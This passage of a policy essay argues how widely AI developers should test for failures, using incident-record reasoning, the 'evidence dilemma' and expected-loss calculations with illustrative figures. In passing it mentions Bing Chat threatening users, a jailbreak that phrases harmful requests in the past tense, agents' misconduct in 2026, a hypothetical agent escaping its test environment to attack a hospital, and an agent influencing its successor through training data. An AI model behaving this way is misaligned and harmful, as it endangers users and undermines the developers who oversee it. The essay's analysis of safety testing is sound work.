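Testing only for failures in the record also misses risks that the record leaves out. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) argue in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that governments that wait for strong evidence will systematically neglect some risks, because companies disclose selectively and some harms are hard to measure. After Bing Chat threatened users in February 2023, Microsoft fixed the problems but never published a report on their causes. Other developers could see that a chatbot might behave this way, but they had little information to help them design a test for the cause.

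The record also lags behind events because some incidents are disclosed late, as the Australian Medicare breach was. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* gives another example, a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, a library of software packages, which also came to light only after the Hugging Face breach.

A short record without failures is weak evidence of safety. Casper and colleagues give the example of the space shuttle Challenger, which had nine successful launches before it exploded on its tenth in 1986. If each launch had carried a 28% chance of disaster, there would still have been about a 5% chance of nine successes in a row. Casper and colleagues say those successes contributed to engineers neglecting safety warnings. Because there were warnings, the Challenger case supports recording near misses and staff concerns more than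 it supports testing for failures nobody has seen any sign of.

Research on the ozone layer supports testing for failures beyond those in the record. Casper and colleagues quote the historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway, who describe how scientists predicted damage to the ozone layer before anyone had detected it. The prediction gave them a reason to look for it. A team that tests only for recorded failures would not check for a predicted one, even if the theory behind the prediction were good.

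The systems also change, so a run of mild incidents may not continue. *AI Is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor on the forum LessWrong, accepts that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first but denies that this makes AI a normal technology. It allows that some of their policy conclusions may be right anyway. The objection matters most to testers for failures so severe that society could not recover and learn from them. A team can rebuild the Hugging Face breach as a test because the company survived and people investigated. After a large enough catastrophe, there might be nobody able to investigate.

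### The evidence dilemma

Governments face a similar choice, which *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls the "evidence dilemma". AI systems improve quickly, but evidence about their risks emerges slowly. Acting early may entrench measures that don't work, but waiting for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm. The previous edition, *International AI Safety Report* (2025), warned that waiting could "even make mitigation impossible" if capabilities leapt suddenly. The 2026 edition makes no policy recommendations. Its writing group included both Casper and Kapoor, and Narayanan was a senior adviser, so people who disagree about what to do can apparently accept this account of the problem.

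An unnecessary test does less harm than an unnecessary regulation. If a government wrongly bans a product, the public loses its benefits, but a team that runs an unnecessary test loses only the time and money spent on it. Waiting too long can be as harmful in testing as in regulation, because a team that waits for an incident before testing has chosen to let the first case happen to someone.

However, wider testing can't remove the dilemma. Bengio and colleagues conclude that tests before release cannot anticipate every way a system might fail. In one study, researchers got past a model's safety training by putting harmful requests in the past tense. If testers can miss a change of tense, they will also miss some unprecedented failures, even with a large budget.

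### How each side replies

Casper and colleagues answer the charge of speculation by separating two kinds of rule. Substantive rules limit what developers may do with their systems, like a ban on a food ingredient. Process rules govern how developers work, like a requirement to print nutrition facts. They accept that weak evidence can be a good reason to delay a substantive rule, but they think it is a reason to adopt process rules sooner, because those rules produce the missing evidence. The 15 process rules they list include risk assessments by developers and by independent third parties.

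By this reasoning, a lack of incidents is a poor excuse for not testing. The argument is strongest when the test is cheap. Casper and colleagues defend one of their proposals, a register of large models, by saying that a mistake would only mean extra paperwork for some companies. A test programme costing millions of dollars a year is a heavier burden, especially for a small developer. They reply that the major developers have already promised to carry out risk assessments, but this promise doesn't settle how extensive those assessments should be.

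Kapoor and Narayanan returned to the subject in 2026 in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*. They accept some precaution, but say restrictions need a stronger justification when they target harms that haven't happened, burden companies that aren't directly responsible for the harm, or bypass normal democratic processes. They rate a proposal for voluntary testing before release as fairly mild and think it could give defenders time to prepare for new capabilities.

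Their point about responsibility applies more to misuse than to agents acting on their own. If a criminal uses a model to attack a hospital, the developer made the tool but did not choose the target. If the developer's own agent leaves its test environment and attacks the hospital, the developer is much more directly responsible, so it is fairer to make the developer pay for tests of that failure.

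Kapoor and Narayanan also concede that governments have invested too little in resilience. They describe the American response as underwhelming and say that schools, hospitals and power grids are at real risk. In their history of computer security, bug bounties and better software updates eventually made computer worms less dangerous, but only after the worms had caused billions of dollars in damage. A team that narrows its tests because it expects society to cope with surprises should check that the relevant defences exist.

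The two sides also disagree less about evidence than their slogans suggest. Casper and colleagues criticise a 2024 article, led by Rishi Bommasani of Stanford, for demanding a high standard of evidence before governments adopt firm policies. But a year later Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) wrote in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* that evidence includes modelling, simulations and adversarial testing as well as observed harm. By that standard, a hazard analysis or a simulated attack could justify a test even if no incident does.

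*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper, takes a position between the two. It argues that precautions against severe harm are more likely to backfire when evidence is limited, so the developer should address some risks now and defer others until there is more evidence. According to the paper, deferring them should be safe because AI capabilities don't usually jump suddenly, which should leave time to foresee a deferred risk. That depends on somebody noticing the signs, and Anthropic's pre-release tests did not indicate how severe its agents' misconduct would be in 2026.

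### A scope that widens with the cost of failure

One compromise is to widen the scope of testing as the consequences of failure grow, much as regulators require a dam above a town to withstand a larger flood than a dam above empty fields. To do this, a team needs to estimate the cost of each extension of its tests, how much that extension reduces the chance of a severe failure, and how much harm such a failure would do.

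As an illustration with invented figures, suppose a company can choose among three annual testing programmes. Replaying recorded failures costs $1 million a year and leaves a 3% yearly chance of a severe failure. Adding tests for reasonably expected failures brings the total to $4 million and leaves a 1% chance. Adding tests for unprecedented failures as well brings the total to $20 million and leaves a 0.8% chance.

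An extension pays for itself, on average, if a severe failure would cost more than

extra cost of testing ÷ reduction in the yearly chance of failure.

Adding reasonably expected failures costs an extra $3 million and lowers the chance of a failure by 2 percentage points. This is worthwhile if a failure would cost more than $3 million ÷ 0.02, or $150 million. Adding unprecedented failures costs an extra $16 million and lowers the chance by only 0.2 percentage points, so it is worthwhile if a failure would cost more than $16 million ÷ 0.002, or $8 billion.

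The next table adds the cost of testing to the expected loss from failure for three companies with different amounts at stake.

| What the tests cover | Yearly total if a failure costs $50 million | If it costs $1 billion | If it costs $20 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded failures | **$2.5 million** | $31 million | $601 million |
| Recorded and reasonably expected failures | $4.5 million | **$14 million** | $204 million |
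| All three classes | $20.4 million | $28 million | **$180 million** |

The cheapest programme for each company is in bold. The company with $50 million at stake should test only for recorded failures. The one with $1 billion at stake should also test for reasonably expected failures, and the one with $20 billion at stake should test for all three classes.

The company could buy only part of the programme of unprecedented tests. Suppose $2 million would pay for the most promising tests and lower the chance of failure by 0.1 percentage points. Those tests would be worthwhile if a failure would cost more than $2 billion. Spending the remaining $14 million to lower the chance by another 0.1 points would be worthwhile only if a failure would cost more than $14 billion.

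Better preparation for a failure may also be a better use of the money. If a severe failure would cost $8 billion and has a 1% chance of happening each year, the expected loss is $80 million a year. Spending $16 million on tests for unprecedented failures would cut that loss by $16 million. If spending the same amount on emergency shutdowns and faster warnings to victims reduced the damage from every severe failure by a quarter, it would cut the expected loss by $20 million. This is the strongest practical form of Narayanan and Kapoor's case for resilience, because the preparations would also help with failures that the tests missed.

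### The number no record supplies

The $8 billion threshold depends almost entirely on the estimate that testing for unprecedented failures lowers the yearly chance by 0.2 points. Small changes in that estimate move the threshold by billions of dollars.

| Reduction in the yearly chance of a severe failure | Tests for unprecedented failures pay if a failure would cost more than |
|---|---|
| 0.02 points | $80 billion |
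| 0.1 points | $16 billion |
| 0.2 points | $8 billion |
| 0.4 points | $4 billion |
| 0.8 points | $2 billion |

The reduction is the yearly chance of a severe unprecedented failure, multiplied by the share of such failures the tests would find and the share of those the developer would fix. If the chance is 0.5%, the tests find half and the fixes work 80% of the time, the reduction is 0.2 percentage points. If the chance is 0.2%, the tests find a fifth and the fixes work half the time, it is 0.02 percentage points. Both sets of assumptions seem plausible, but the resulting thresholds differ by a factor of ten.

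An incident record contains no unprecedented failures, so it can't show how severe one would be or whether a test would have found it in time. A Good–Turing estimate can suggest only how likely the next recorded incident is to be of a new kind.

Nor could researchers realistically measure the reduction by comparing companies. Suppose half of all developers tested for unprecedented failures and the other half didn't. Researchers would need about 35,000 company-years of data from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between a 1% and a 0.8% yearly failure rate at the usual 5% significance level. With 20 developers in each group, that would take about 1,750 years, and the two groups would have roughly 630 severe failures in total over that period.

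The benefit of testing for reasonably expected failures is easier to estimate, though still not easy. Comparing a 3% rate with a 1% rate in the same way would take about 770 company-years per group, which is also too long to wait. But the team could compare a dated list of its tests with the following year's incidents. This would give some evidence about whether the tests cover the failures that occur, although it wouldn't directly measure the reduction in risk.

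If the true reduction lies between 0.02 and 0.8 points, tests for unprecedented failures are worth the money when a failure would cost more than $80 billion, but not when it would cost less than $2 billion. Only companies whose potential loss falls between these figures need a better estimate. The maker of a scheduling assistant with no access to anything important could probably stop at reasonably expected failures, while a developer whose model might help someone start a pandemic should also test for unprecedented ones.

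The average cost of a severe failure is also uncertain, because the worst cases can dominate it. Suppose 99 in 100 severe failures cost $500 million and the other costs $1 trillion. The average is then about $10.5 billion, above the $8 billion threshold. If only 1 in 1,000 costs $1 trillion, the average falls to about $1.5 billion, below even the lowest threshold in the table. A record of a few dozen severe failures would be too small to tell these two rates apart.

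The estimate also depends on how far the damage spreads. Trout and colleagues warn that a catastrophe with about $100 billion in direct damage could erase several trillion dollars of economic output if it set off a slowdown and insurers suddenly withdrew cover. They compare this to the aftermath of the 11 September 2001 attacks, when the loss of terrorism insurance froze construction projects and grounded aircraft.

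### Who should set the number

Developers are poorly placed to decide how much risk the public should accept, even though they can best estimate what their tests find. Many of the people harmed by an AI failure would be neither the system's developers nor their customers, and a company that delays a release for more tests may lose business to a less careful rival. Bengio and colleagues report that AI companies often set their tolerance for risk implicitly, through their policies and practices.

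A limit on what the company can lose makes the problem worse. Suppose a failure would cost the public $20 billion, but the company can lose only the $5 billion it is worth. Testing for unprecedented failures would save the public an expected $40 million a year, more than the extra $16 million it costs. It would save the company only $10 million, so a company that considered only its own losses would not do it.

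Insurance could make a company take some of these losses into account, since an insurer can charge more for a poorly tested system. Trout and colleagues doubt that ordinary insurance can cover society-wide risks, such as a loss of control over AI or the collapse of critical infrastructure. They suggest arrangements such as catastrophe bonds, a mutual insurer owned by the developers it covers, and government guarantees. If taxpayers guarantee the largest losses, they have a strong claim to help decide how much testing is done beforehand.

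A regulator can also see the combined risk. If 20 developers each had an independent 1% yearly chance of a severe failure, the chance of at least one such failure would be about 18% a year. Lowering each developer's chance to 0.8% would reduce the combined chance to about 15%, a difference that no single developer would see in its own accounts.

A public body and the developer could reasonably split the decision. The public body would set the acceptable level of risk and say which losses to count, as the National Academies proposed for dams. The developer would estimate how much its tests reduce the risk, publish its reasoning and let independent experts challenge the estimate. For each test of an unprecedented failure, the developer would also have to describe how the failure could happen and what result would make it drop the test. This would recover some of the outside scrutiny that comes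 with limiting tests to what the record supports.

A split would not resolve disagreements about values. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a democratic government shouldn't restrict people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that others can reasonably reject, and should prefer policies that remain useful even if the government's assumptions prove wrong. An expensive testing requirement could fail that standard if it kept small developers out of the market. A public test laboratory open to any developer might meet the standard more easily, though taxpayers would have to fund the laboratory.

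### What expected loss leaves out

Averages are a reasonable guide when losses are small enough to recover from and frequent enough to even out. A 1% chance of losing $8 billion has the same expected cost as a certain loss of $80 million, but a company that can survive losing $80 million might not survive losing $8 billion. The same applies to a society facing an irreversible catastrophe, so a government might pay for tests that cost more than the expected losses they would prevent. The Army Corps made a similar judgement in 1952 when it told engineers not to size flood defences by average annual benefits alone.

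Assigning a very large loss to catastrophe doesn't fix the calculation. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that some people treat human extinction as an almost unlimited loss because it would prevent all future lives. If the loss were unlimited, any test with the slightest chance of preventing extinction would justify any expense. A team could then justify thousands of tests for mechanisms that almost certainly don't exist, and could no longer use the calculation to decide where to stop.

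Expected loss also adds together harms to different people. A $1 billion loss might mean small refunds to millions of customers or, if each life is valued at $10 million, the deaths of a hundred hospital patients. The patients may never have agreed to use the system or benefited from it, which is a reason to require more testing in the second case even though the totals match.

Tests can themselves cause harm, as the 2026 incidents showed, and the company should add that risk to their cost. The calculation also leaves out the benefit of what other developers can learn. If one company spends $16 million and discovers that an agent can influence its successor through training data, every other developer can test for the same mechanism at a fraction of the price, provided the company publishes what it found.
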